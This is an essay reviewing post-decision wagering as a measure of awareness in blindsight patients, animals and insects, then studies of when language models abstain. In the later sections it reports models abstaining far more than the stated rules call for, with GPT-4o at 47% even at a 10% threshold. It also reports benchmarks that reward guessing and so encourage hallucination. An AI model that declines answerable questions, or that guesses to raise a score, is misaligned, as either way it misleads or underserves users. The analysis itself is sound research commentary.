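Persaud argues that people often report less than they know. They may be unsure of their strategy, afraid of being wrong or unable to put it into words. Betting money gives them a reason to use whatever they know. Bets also avoid words such as "aware", which people interpret differently. Persaud recalls a patient with amnesia whom Édouard Claparède described in 1911. After he pricked her with a hidden pin, she withdrew her hand whenever she saw him, but denied remembering anything. When pressed for a reason, she eventually said that you never know who might have a pin in their hand.

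Bets are also useful with children too young to understand questions about confidence. Ruffman and colleagues asked three-year-olds where a character in a story would go. The children often looked at the right place but named the wrong one. They bet counters, later exchanged for stickers, on the place they had named, apparently without using the knowledge that guided their gaze.

Koch and Preuschoff (2007), in *Betting the house on consciousness*, welcomed wagering as a way to avoid the old problem that asking people to report their awareness changes it. They call betting more natural than introspection and suggest that choosing the more profitable outcome has "a close and intimate connection to awareness" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Wagering vs. lab introspection*, 2007).

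The Iowa experiment is their best example of questions changing awareness, and it may explain an earlier disagreement. Bechara and colleagues had asked players open questions and concluded that they chose well before they knew which decks were good. Maia and McClelland asked for numbers and concluded that players did know. If detailed questions make people aware, both could be right. But working out what ten cards from a deck would earn may also teach people something new. Pasquali and colleagues point out that the questions improved the bets without changing which decks people chose. That could happen even if people had learned something new, because a rough impression is enough to pick the better deck, while a cautious person may need a better estimate before doubling the stake.

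Betting also doesn't clearly solve the problem of under-reporting. In Dienes and Seth's comparison, people gave low responses more often when they bet than when they stated their confidence.

### One signal and a strict criterion

Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris asked whether GY's results could have come from someone who based both the answer and the bet on the same sensory evidence. If so, the results would not establish a lack of awareness. Persaud reports that they found a signal detection model could mimic GY's behaviour in the yes-or-no task simply by requiring stronger evidence for a high bet than for an answer.

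An ordinary dislike of losing could explain the 48%. An ideal observer that is right 70% of the time, and favours neither answer, will bet high on 48% of its correct answers if its betting threshold is 73%. The average loss aversion that Fleming and Dolan measured in healthy people implies the same threshold.

Persaud replies that the method assumes nothing about whether people use the same information for the decision and the bet. If GY did use the same information for both, he used it profitably for the decision but unprofitably for the bet, which Persaud finds hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. But a strict criterion for betting would also explain this, and that explanation applies equally to people with normal vision. Fleming and Dolan's participants also passed up profitable bets, and did so more often as the stakes grew, even though they recognised the words just as well.

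Persaud's case is stronger for the location task. A strict criterion makes high bets rare, but it should make them rarest after errors. If there were two equally likely positions, an ideal observer with GY's accuracy on faint stimuli that bet high on 16% of its correct choices would bet high on only 3% of its errors. GY bet high on 23% of his. For the stronger stimuli, the same calculation predicts 24%, close to GY's 20%. So one signal and a strict criterion can account for his bets on the stronger stimuli but not on the faint ones.

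Some of the evidence that guided GY's choices about faint stimuli apparently did not guide his bets. Alternatively, his criterion for betting high may have varied from trial to trial. Seth, Dienes and colleagues (2008) warn in *Measuring consciousness* that such variation makes bets less sensitive to what a person knows. A person with only a vague hunch might well bet high on a whim now and then.

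The grammar results are less clear. People bet high after 33% of their errors, while an ideal observer with the same accuracy and the same share of high bets after correct answers would do so after 10%. But the published figures pool many people, and mixing bold and cautious bettors raises the expected share above 10%.

Szczepanowski (2010), in *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished*, objects to the chi-square test that Persaud and colleagues used to look for a relation between accuracy and bets. Szczepanowski argues that this test cannot detect partial independence, and prefers log-linear models, which can describe several relations within one table of counts. Szczepanowski concludes from a reanalysis with these models that GY was partly aware of having information about whether he was right.

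An invented example shows how a simple table can hide such information. Suppose a person answers "yes" on 120 trials, 80 of them correctly, and "no" on 80 trials, 60 of them correctly. After "yes", the person bets high on 75% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. After "no", the person bets high on only 10% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Bets are related to accuracy after both answers, but pooling the answers gives rates of 47% for correct answers and 45% for wrong ones, which almost removes the relation.

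Even without this problem, a non-significant test would be weak evidence that a subject lacks awareness, particularly if the subject seldom bets high. To infer a lack of awareness from poor bets, an experimenter would need enough trials to show that type 2 sensitivity is close to zero rather than modest, and would need to show that the same person bets well on clear stimuli with the same payoffs. GY did bet well on clear stimuli. For the faint stimuli, the evidence supports a large but incomplete loss of information between the choice and the bet.

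### Knowing and seeing

Even if GY's bets had no relation to his accuracy, it would not follow that he saw nothing, as Seth argues in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008). A bet depends on what a person knows about whether a decision was correct, while sensory consciousness is the experience of seeing, hearing or feeling something.

High bets and visual experience can each occur without the other. A person might see a brief flash without being able to tell whether it was a square or a circle. If asked to name the shape, the person would bet low despite having had a visual experience. Seth and colleagues note that a patient with blindsight could consciously know where something is without consciously seeing it. Such a patient might think "it's on the left" but have no impression of anything there, and should then bet high.

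For grammar tasks, Seth and colleagues distinguish judgement knowledge (knowing that a sentence is wrong) from structural knowledge (knowing which rule it breaks). Native speakers often have the first without the second. A high bet on a string of letters shows at most that the person is aware of the judgement. The rules behind it may remain unconscious, so an experimenter who wants to test awareness of the rules has to ask what the judgement was based on, such as a guess, intuition, memory or a rule.

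Seth also argues that wagering can't measure awareness directly, because experience is subjective and no behaviour gives direct access to it. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey replied in *Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008) that experiments show what post-decision wagering measures. Experiments can show when bets agree with reports, and when each changes. But if someone bets badly on something they say they saw, we can't tell from the experiment which measure to believe without a theory of consciousness.

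Seth's broader point would also apply to verbal reports, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. The distinction between knowing and seeing is more useful in practice. Overgaard, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) conclude that asking people directly about their experience is a better way to measure consciousness than wagers or confidence ratings. This seems right for studies of perception, where the experience itself is in question. But a confidence rating or a no-loss gamble is a more direct test of whether students know when they know a grammatical rule.

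### Good bets without awareness

Inferring awareness from good bets also has problems. People in the Iowa task see the result of every bet. Pasquali and colleagues point out that players could learn from these results to bet high on certain decks, just as they learn to choose them, without being aware of why. Seth and colleagues describe a person who always believes they are guessing but has unconsciously learned to bet well. Withholding the results until the end, as in the no-loss experiments, makes this kind of learning much harder.

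Pasquali and colleagues also built artificial neural networks that bet on their own answers. One network learned to reproduce the patterns it received. A set of units then calculated the difference between each input and its output, and a second network used these differences to choose a high or low bet. To imitate blindsight, the researchers added noise to the patterns.

The networks were right on 78.5% of noisy patterns and 80% of clear ones. They made advantageous wagers on 48.5% of noisy patterns and 66% of clear ones. The researchers concluded that the simulation closely matched GY's results.

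The detailed figures, however, suggest that noise mostly made the networks more cautious. They bet high after 37% of correct answers and 9% of errors when the patterns were noisy, and after 63% and 23% when the patterns were clear. Their type 2 d' was therefore about the same, at 0.99 and 1.09. This resembles Clifford and colleagues' explanation of GY more than GY's performance in the location task, where the bets hardly separated correct choices from errors.

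But the networks show that a very simple system can bet well. In the grammar simulation, the second network first learned to bet on random patterns. The researchers then reset the first network and trained it on strings of letters, leaving the second network's connections unchanged. After brief training, the system bet high on 51% of its correct answers and 30% of its errors. It had transferred its betting to new material, and in monkeys such transfer is one of the stronger kinds of evidence for metacognition. Pasquali and colleagues do not claim that any of the networks were conscious, and that would be hard to argue.

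*People Show “Blind Insight” Into Decision Making Performance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people whose decisions were no better than chance were still more confident when they were right. The researchers, including Dienes and Seth, called this blind insight, the reverse of blindsight. They argued that confidence must draw on something other than the signal behind the decision, because that signal was too unreliable to have produced it.

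This is evidence against models in which the choice and the confidence always come from the same signal. It is weaker evidence for unconscious metacognition, because people may have been aware of whatever made them more confident, even if it didn't help them decide. The result may also have a simpler explanation, since Sherman and Seth (2024) report in *Knowing that you know that you know?* that a heuristic involving extreme confidence can produce above-chance metacognitive discrimination.

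Neither the networks nor blind insight shows that people can bet well on something they say they did not see. In 2008, Seth and colleagues described this as entirely possible but not yet shown. They had also found the reverse in unpublished work, where people reported being aware of something but bet on it indiscriminately. A direct test would ask people on every trial what they saw and how much they would stake on their answer. It would score the bets only on trials where people reported no experience at all, because even a faint glimpse could support a good bet.

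Even a positive result would be open to dispute. Someone who reports no experience may have seen a little but set a strict criterion for saying so. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* calls this the criterion problem and notes that it can make reports underestimate or overestimate awareness. Wagering was meant to avoid this problem, but the test would rely on reports to judge whether wagering works.

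### What different theories make of a bet

Whether metacognition is evidence of consciousness depends on the theory. Seth and colleagues distinguish three groups. Worldly discrimination theory holds that people are conscious of anything they can distinguish by choosing correctly. Integration theories, such as global workspace theory, hold that conscious information is widely available to different processes in the brain. Higher-order thought theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware, or disposed to be aware, of being in it.

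| Theory | Profitable bets | Unprofitable bets despite good choices |
|---|---|---|
| Worldly discrimination | Add nothing, since the correct choices already show consciousness | Do not count against consciousness |
| Integration | Suggest that the information reached a further process | Suggest that its use was limited, but do not exclude experience |
| Higher-order thought | Support the kind of self-knowledge that the theory requires | Count against consciousness, if the subject understands the bet and wants to win |

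On the first theory, GY saw the faint stimuli consciously because he could locate them. Most people would find this strange, since GY says he was guessing. Seth and colleagues also point out that patients with blindsight do not spontaneously try to use what they can detect, which integration theories explain well. On these theories, a bet is one more use of the information, so it is reasonable evidence of awareness but no more essential than any other use.

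Bets matter most under higher-order theories, but even there, betting well doesn't fully match the awareness those theories require. Being aware of seeing red is different from estimating the chance that "red" is the correct answer. The networks made a version of that estimate, and Pasquali and colleagues suggest that simple representations of this kind are unconscious unless the system forms further representations of them. A person could also be aware of seeing red but be too cautious to bet on it.

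*Consciousness Under the Spotlight* cites an argument by Szczepanowski and Pessoa that reverses the usual interpretation. They argue that success in choosing may reflect raw experience more directly than ratings do, while a judgement of one's own accuracy may reflect access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and action. If they are right, a subject could have rich experiences but almost no ability to bet on them.

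### Wagers and animal experience

Experimenters can give animals the same tests of awareness as people, and the results are a little awkward for anyone who accepts the original inference from good betting to awareness. Dienes and Seth observe that, by the two criteria, Shields and colleagues' rhesus monkeys would have conscious knowledge, because their accuracy rose with their stakes, and also unconscious knowledge, because their accuracy was well above chance even at the lowest stake. Middlebrooks and Sommer's monkeys did better, since only 25% of their low bets were on correct choices, exactly what guessing among four locations would give. By these criteria, these monkeys were more fully aware of what they knew than the people in the grammar task were.

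The monkeys' good bets don't establish that they were more conscious than the people, because the monkeys had practised betting for thousands of trials and their task was different. But anyone who takes GY's poor bets as evidence that he lacked awareness should, to be consistent, take the monkeys' good bets as at least some evidence that they had it. It would be evidence that they were aware of what they knew, and it would be strongest on a higher-order theory.

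Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, give metacognition a modest role. They describe it as a component of self-recognition and a common indicator of higher-order consciousness, or awareness of one's own mental states. Most of their review covers other possible signs of experience, such as emotion-like states, attention and active sleep. For example, bees approach an ambiguous colour faster after an unexpected drop of sugar water, as if they had become optimistic. They also roll small balls repeatedly without any reward.

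In discussing metacognition, they describe the honeybees that left difficult trials and did the same in a new task. They accept that learned associations could explain the results and ask for tests closer to those used with mammals. They still conclude from the evidence as a whole that it is increasingly probable that insects have some form of subjective experience. Their case therefore doesn't depend on metacognition, which is only a small part of it.

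Chittka and colleagues also consider the objection that someone could program an unconscious robot to behave in all these ways. They reply that evolution would not wastefully produce animals that only pretend to pass tests for consciousness. This reply is less convincing for betting than for some of their other examples. Avoiding likely errors is useful to an animal whether or not it feels anything, so an animal that bets well need not be pretending. Pasquali and colleagues' networks did something similar with a few layers of units. Chittka and colleagues themselves warn that apparent signs of feeling can mislead. Even a decapitated cockroach can develop learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to escape something unpleasant.

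Failing a test is even weaker evidence about awareness than passing it. Chittka and colleagues discuss paper wasps that saw a mark on their own face in a mirror and touched the mirror instead of grooming the mark. The wasps may have taken the reflection for a stranger, and no animal can be expected to understand a mirror at first sight. An animal may likewise fail a wagering task because it has not learned the two decisions or the value of each bet, or because the payoffs don't make the low bet worth choosing. Foote and Crystal's rats, for example, could not have earned more food by declining the test.

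Whether good betting shows conscious awareness matters for moral standing if an animal's interests count because it can feel pain or pleasure. But wagering tasks test how well an animal can use information about its own accuracy, and an animal could suffer without being able to judge whether it had classified a tone correctly. Young children feel pain before they can learn to bet, and their inability to bet is not a good reason to ignore that pain.

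Failing a wagering test is weak evidence against consciousness if we expect most conscious species to fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that we think a species has a 50% chance of being conscious, and that 30% of conscious species and 10% of unconscious species would pass the test. A pass would raise the probability that the species is conscious to 75%, and a failure would lower it to 44%. If instead 25% of unconscious species could pass by using simple learned rules, a pass would raise the probability to 55% and a failure would lower it to 48%.

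For decisions about how to treat animals, it makes more sense to look for signs of feeling. Researchers have studied, for instance, whether animals trade off a painful stimulus against a reward, and Chittka and colleagues mention such trade-offs as a possible indicator of sentience. These trade-offs don't prove that an animal feels pain either, but tests for them concern pain and don't require the animal to know whether it has given the right answer.

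## Giving a language model the option to abstain

A language model that answers "I don't know" is declining a test, much as a monkey does when it takes the sure bet. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took this idea from the animal work, including the experiments by Kepecs, by Foote and Crystal, and by Kiani and Shadlen. They treat abstention as a second decision. The model forms an answer with some confidence C that it is right, then compares C with a threshold T. The chance that it abstains is

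σ((T − C)/τ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The policy temperature τ sets how sharp the boundary is. If confidence is 10 points below the threshold, the model abstains 88% of the time when τ is 5 points, but only 62% of the time when τ is 20.

The researchers made models answer every question, then let them abstain, then altered one model's internal activity, and finally told the models which threshold to use.

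### Reading confidence from the answer probabilities

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. Kumaran and colleagues made them multiple-choice by having a small model generate three wrong answers to each. For a question about who won a particular engineering award in 2010, the options included two plausible names and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 63.7% of 1,000 questions correctly when it had no option to abstain.

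To answer, a model gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Log-probability confidence is the probability of the option it chose. These probabilities were much too high, so the researchers corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number before the conversion:

probability of option i = e^(zᵢ/s) / Σ e^(zⱼ/s)

Here z is a logit and s is the scaling temperature, which is separate from the policy temperature. Suppose the four logits are 8, 4, 2 and 0. With s at 1, the model is 98% confident in its top option. With s at 4.1, the value for GPT-4o, the top option is the same but the model's confidence in it is 57%.

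The researchers chose s on a separate set of 1,000 questions to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. On the main questions, scaling cut the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from 26 points to 4. DeepSeek 671B was so overconfident that it needed an s of 29.3.

Calibrated confidence can still be a poor guide to which answers are right. A model that is right 64% of the time and always 64% confident is perfectly calibrated, but it is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The area under the type 2 ROC curve measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the main questions, it was 0.75 for GPT-4o and between 0.63 and 0.70 for the other three models. The researchers also report 0.90 for GPT-4o, but that figure comes from the calibration questions.

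### Adding a fifth option

Next, the models received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt told them to be very careful because some questions might have no correct answer, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question actually had a correct answer.

| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Correct, with the option to abstain | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
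|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the shares of correct and wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues print slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen, which don't match those shares. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe only models that abstain readily when urged to.

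All four models were more accurate when they chose to answer than when they had to, which is the chosen-forced advantage from the animal experiments. For GPT-4o, the advantage was about 5 percentage points. If GPT-4o had given the same answers as it did when it had to answer, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered, so its abstentions separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly.

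GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence was low in the first phase. Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with other possible influences: the question's difficulty (measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled), how much relevant text a Wikipedia search found, and a numerical summary of the question's wording. Confidence had about nine times the effect of any of these.

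That ratio probably overstates the importance of confidence, because the rival explanations were measured poorly, which makes them look weaker than they are. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which then scored zero, and the summary of the wording kept only 23% of the variation in the original representation. Even with every predictor included, the statistical model's pseudo-R² was only 0.14, where 0 means no better than assuming a constant rate of abstention. Confidence was the best predictor tested, but most of what determines whether GPT-4o abstains on a given question remains unexplained.

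The fitted curve also gives an implied threshold, the confidence at which the language model is as likely to answer as to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77% for GPT-4o, 38% for Gemma, 74% for DeepSeek and 68% for Qwen. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain. They attribute it to a statistical model with confidence as the only predictor, but the coefficients they publish for that model give 56%, while the full model gives 77%. A rough calculation from GPT-4o's abstention rate, assuming its average confidence was close to its accuracy, gives about 70%.

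### How this differs from an animal's opt-out

The model receives no reward that would determine what threshold it should use. Only the prompt's wording suggests how bad an error is, and a high threshold may just reflect the prompt's request for caution.

Abstention is also offered alongside the answers, like the "uncertain" key in the older opt-out tasks. Smith and colleagues' response-strength explanation could therefore apply, in which a subject declines whenever no answer is strong enough. The models picked in a very similar way, by printing the option with the highest probability, except for DeepSeek, whose answers involved some random sampling. If the abstain option always started with much the same logit, a model would abstain when no answer stood out, without estimating its chance of being right.

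The design has an advantage that animal experiments can't have, because the researchers could ask a model the same question twice, with and without the option to abstain, and it would not remember the first time. They therefore had a primary choice and a confidence value for every question, including those on which the model later abstained. The two phases don't match perfectly, however. When GPT-4o could abstain, it still ranked its first-phase answer highest among the four in only 82% of cases.

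### When abstaining paid

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses k points. Over 1,000 questions, GPT-4o scores 637 − 363k when it has to answer and 300 − 134k when it may abstain. With the option to abstain, it gives 337 fewer correct answers and makes 229 fewer errors, so its score improves only if k is above 337/229, or about 1.5.

With these payoffs, the betting threshold is k/(1 + k), so a threshold of 77% corresponds to a k of about 3.3. At that penalty, the option to abstain improves GPT-4o's score from −561 to −142, but abstaining on every question would have scored 0. With the option, 69% of the answers it gave were right, whereas a subject that answers only when it is at least 77% likely to be right should be right more than 77% of the time. GPT-4o did not switch sharply from abstaining to answering at the threshold, and its confidence was an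 imperfect guide to whether it was right, so it gave many answers that it should have withheld.

k must be below 300/134, or about 2.2, for GPT-4o to beat a policy of never answering. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other models.

| Model | Penalties at which its abstentions paid | Penalty that suits its implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 to 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.6 |
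| DeepSeek 671B | 1.9 to 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.4 to 2.5 | 2.1 |

A model would score more by answering every question if the penalty were below its range, and by answering none if the penalty were above it. DeepSeek and Qwen abstained about as often as they should for a penalty within their ranges. Gemma's threshold corresponds to a penalty so small that Gemma should have answered every question.

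### Telling the model the score

C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites Chow for the optimal rule, which is to answer only when confidence is above the betting threshold.

Most tests of language models set that threshold at zero, since they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that developers who select models by such scores end up with models that guess. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini only because it answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini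 abstained often and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, proposed stating a confidence target in the instructions. With a target of t, each error loses t/(1 − t) points, so a target of 75% means losing 3 points per error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version of the rule. All three versions make answering worthwhile above the same confidence threshold.

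| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |
| Both scaled down | 1 − t | 0 | −t |

In the third version, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − t on average, which makes the threshold easy to see. Kalai and colleagues prefer the first version for prompts because a reward of 75% of a point for abstaining is easier to understand than the implications of a penalty of 3.

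An open rubric gives the experimenter a threshold for judging the model's abstentions, which the "safe than sorry" prompt did not. But the rubric only describes a score, and the model earns nothing during the test. The test therefore measures whether the model follows an instruction about stakes, which it may do well or badly regardless of how reliable its confidence is.

### Do models use the threshold they are given?

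In the last phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to privately estimate the probability that their answer was correct, and to give the answer only if this probability was above T%. Otherwise, the models were to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

All four models abstained more as the threshold T rose. But the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model following the instructions would never abstain when T is 10. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at that threshold. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1 point for every 10 points of threshold, far too little to meet the higher thresholds.

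The researchers fitted a curve to each model's abstentions, using T, first-phase confidence and difficulty as predictors. The table shows what the published coefficients imply for a question of average difficulty.

| Model | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence | Threshold at which a model that is 80% confident is equally likely to answer or abstain | Policy temperature, in points |
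|---|---|---|---|
| An obedient model | 1 | 80% | near 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 42% | 31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.7 | 62% | 17 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 96% | 39 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.5 | 70% | 29 |

GPT-4o was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, a stated threshold of 42% was enough to make it abstain half the time. The equivalent threshold for DeepSeek on an average question was 96%, which means it answered too readily. Kumaran and colleagues put DeepSeek's threshold at 76% and describe the model as essentially well calibrated, but their figure leaves out the difficulty term, which amounts to assuming a question that GPT-4o never gets right.

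DeepSeek also shifted very gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rose. With a policy temperature of 39, raising the threshold 39 points above the level at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain would still leave it answering 27% of the time. The threshold and the models' confidence both affected whether these models abstained, but more as separate influences than as two numbers being compared.

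Gemma needed a different prompt. With the wording used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt this way guarantees a large difference in abstention between low and high thresholds, but it doesn't guarantee that Gemma's abstentions will depend on its confidence, so that part of the result is still informative. Because Gemma followed the threshold rule only with some wordings, the result doesn't show that it has a firm grasp of the rule.

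Newer models have done somewhat better, though not well. Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, without answer options, to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025. All four abstained more when the stated threshold was higher. At a penalty of 1 point per error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better if they had never answered.

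The researchers had each model answer twice and then judge whether its answers agreed, and they treated disagreement as an abstention. At a penalty of 1, this method raised the scores of all four models, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Under ordinary scoring with no stated rule, it lowered every model's score because it replaced some correct answers with abstentions.

Moon tested whether abstentions that appear to follow the rule depend on the threshold. The main subjects were 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by less than a percentage point,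 when it should have increased it. Without the line, the same change in threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points.

Inconsistent decisions on a single question are even harder to explain away. If a model's confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold, the model should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Reversals of this kind occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one model. An experimenter can check for them by varying the threshold, without knowing the model's confidence.

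The small models had some of the information they needed to decide when to answer. Moon asked them whether their own answers were correct, converted the responses into calibrated probabilities and had a separate program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the added line, the models answered only 7% on their own. But the program's advantage depended on calibrating it with similar questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on a set about more obscure facts, at a threshold of 75% it scored worse than it would have by never answering.

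These small models are much less capable than the leading ones, and in three of the model families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold. But wording has an effect elsewhere too. Moon cites *I-CALM* (2026), in which models' willingness to answer depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors, although both should matter. A high rate of abstention under a strict rule is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule. To test this, the experimenter has to vary the threshold, keep the wording fixed and check whether the rate of abstention changes.

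### Does confidence cause the abstention?

Phase 1 confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened directly on Gemma, a model whose internal activity they could read and change. Gemma processes text in 62 layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, its activations, represents the text so far. Activation steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs.

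They built the list from questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could abstain. For each question, they calculated the gap between the probability of its best answer and the probability of abstaining. They averaged the activations for 25 questions with a large gap and for 25 with a small one, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the result should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident.

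On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% with the low-confidence push to 54% with the high-confidence push, as it answered questions it would otherwise have declined.

The effect is large, but much of it is unsurprising given how the researchers built the list. Gemma abstains when "5" is more probable than every answer. The researchers looked for the activations that go with a large gap between the best answer and "5" and added them, which widened the gap and reduced abstention. A list that encoded only how likely Gemma was to print "5" could have had the same effect.

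There is some reason to think the list encoded more than that. On the large-gap questions, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 64% and abstention 12%. On the small-gap questions, the averages were 29% and 27%. If we leave out abstention and rescale the answers to add up to 100%, the best answer had roughly 73% in the first group and 40% in the second. The two groups therefore also differed in how strongly Gemma preferred one answer to the others. The list mixes this preference with readiness to abstain, and the steering results don't separate them.

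Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate them with a mediation analysis, which divides an intervention's effect among its possible routes. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstention to the best answer, and 26% to a change in the rule connecting confidence to abstention. They conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged.

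But the shift they measure is a change in the same gap that decides whether Gemma abstains. Suppose Gemma gives its best answer 37%, the other three answers 38% between them and abstention 25%, which are close to the real averages. If the weight of "5", the abstention option, triples while the answers' logits stay the same, abstention rises to 50% and the best answer falls to 25%, because probabilities have to add up to 100%. Gemma now abstains, and the analysis records a large loss of confidence. Yet only Gemma's readiness to abstain has changed, since the best answer still has 49% of the probability given to the four answers.

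The controls test whether question difficulty could explain the result. Easy questions might both respond more to steering and lead to fewer abstentions, which could make confidence appear to affect abstention when it didn't. The researchers added difficulty to the analysis, measured from GPT-4o's answers and then from Gemma's own, and the share attributed to the shift stayed at about 71%. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the measure.

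The test would be stronger if the researchers built the list from the first phase, when "5" wasn't an option, because the list then couldn't encode readiness to choose "5". They could also measure confidence among the four answers alone, as they did when comparing the first two phases. In Fetsch and colleagues' experiment with monkeys, the manipulation was independent of the option to abstain, because the electric current stimulated neurons that respond to motion whether or not there is a sure bet.

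Taken with the other phases, the steering result makes it plausible that confidence influences abstention in Gemma, but it doesn't establish how much of the swing from 66.5% to 7.0% comes from confidence.

### What verbal confidence adds

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model for its verbal confidence. After the first phase, they showed it the question and its answer and had it choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The labels predicted accuracy less well than log-probability confidence did in all four models. Adding them to log-probability confidence still improved the prediction of abstention in every model, though with stated thresholds the improvement was very small for DeepSeek.

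The researchers suggest that a model has an evaluative signal that affects both its stated confidence and whether it abstains. This signal would be partly separate from the strength of the evidence for the model's answer, and could help models detect their own errors.

Their data give little support to that last idea. In Gemma, verbal confidence predicted free abstention better than log-probability confidence did, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of 0.53. A general tendency to sound unsure about certain questions would produce this pattern, because it would lower stated confidence and raise abstention largely regardless of whether the answer was right.

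Gemma's activations support the same conclusion. Activations recorded in the first phase, just before Gemma answered, predicted its later abstentions even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence. The researchers then trained a decoder to tell from the same activations whether the answer was correct. The information it picked up beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance. Something other than confidence therefore helps determine when Gemma abstains, but so far it doesn't appear to be knowledge of its mistakes that the confidence measures missed.

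## Asking a language model to keep or withdraw its answer

In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the option to abstain competed with the answers, so a model might have abstained only because no answer stood out. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) removed this competition by having the model answer first and decide later whether to keep its answer. The design resembles the rat experiments, in which the animal chose a port and then decided how long to stay there.

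The model first answers a question. In a separate exchange, it sees the question and its answer and states its confidence, either by picking one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or by giving a number from 0 to 100. It has not been told that another decision will follow. In a third exchange, it sees the question and its answer again and replies "A" to commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or "B" to abstain, which sends "I don't know" instead. Because the model has no memory of the earlier exchanges and isn't shown the confidence it stated, it can't abstain just to be consistent with a low rating.

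In the animal experiments, the bet is the measure of confidence. Kumaran instead measures a model's confidence first and then tests how well it predicts abstention, so the results can show whether confidence is more closely related to being right or to what the model does next.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered directly. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 again, this time in its reasoning mode, wrote out their reasoning first. All eight models answered questions from SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on scientific subjects. The reasoning models also answered hard questions from SuperGPQA and open-ended ones from Humanity's Last Exam.

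### The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness

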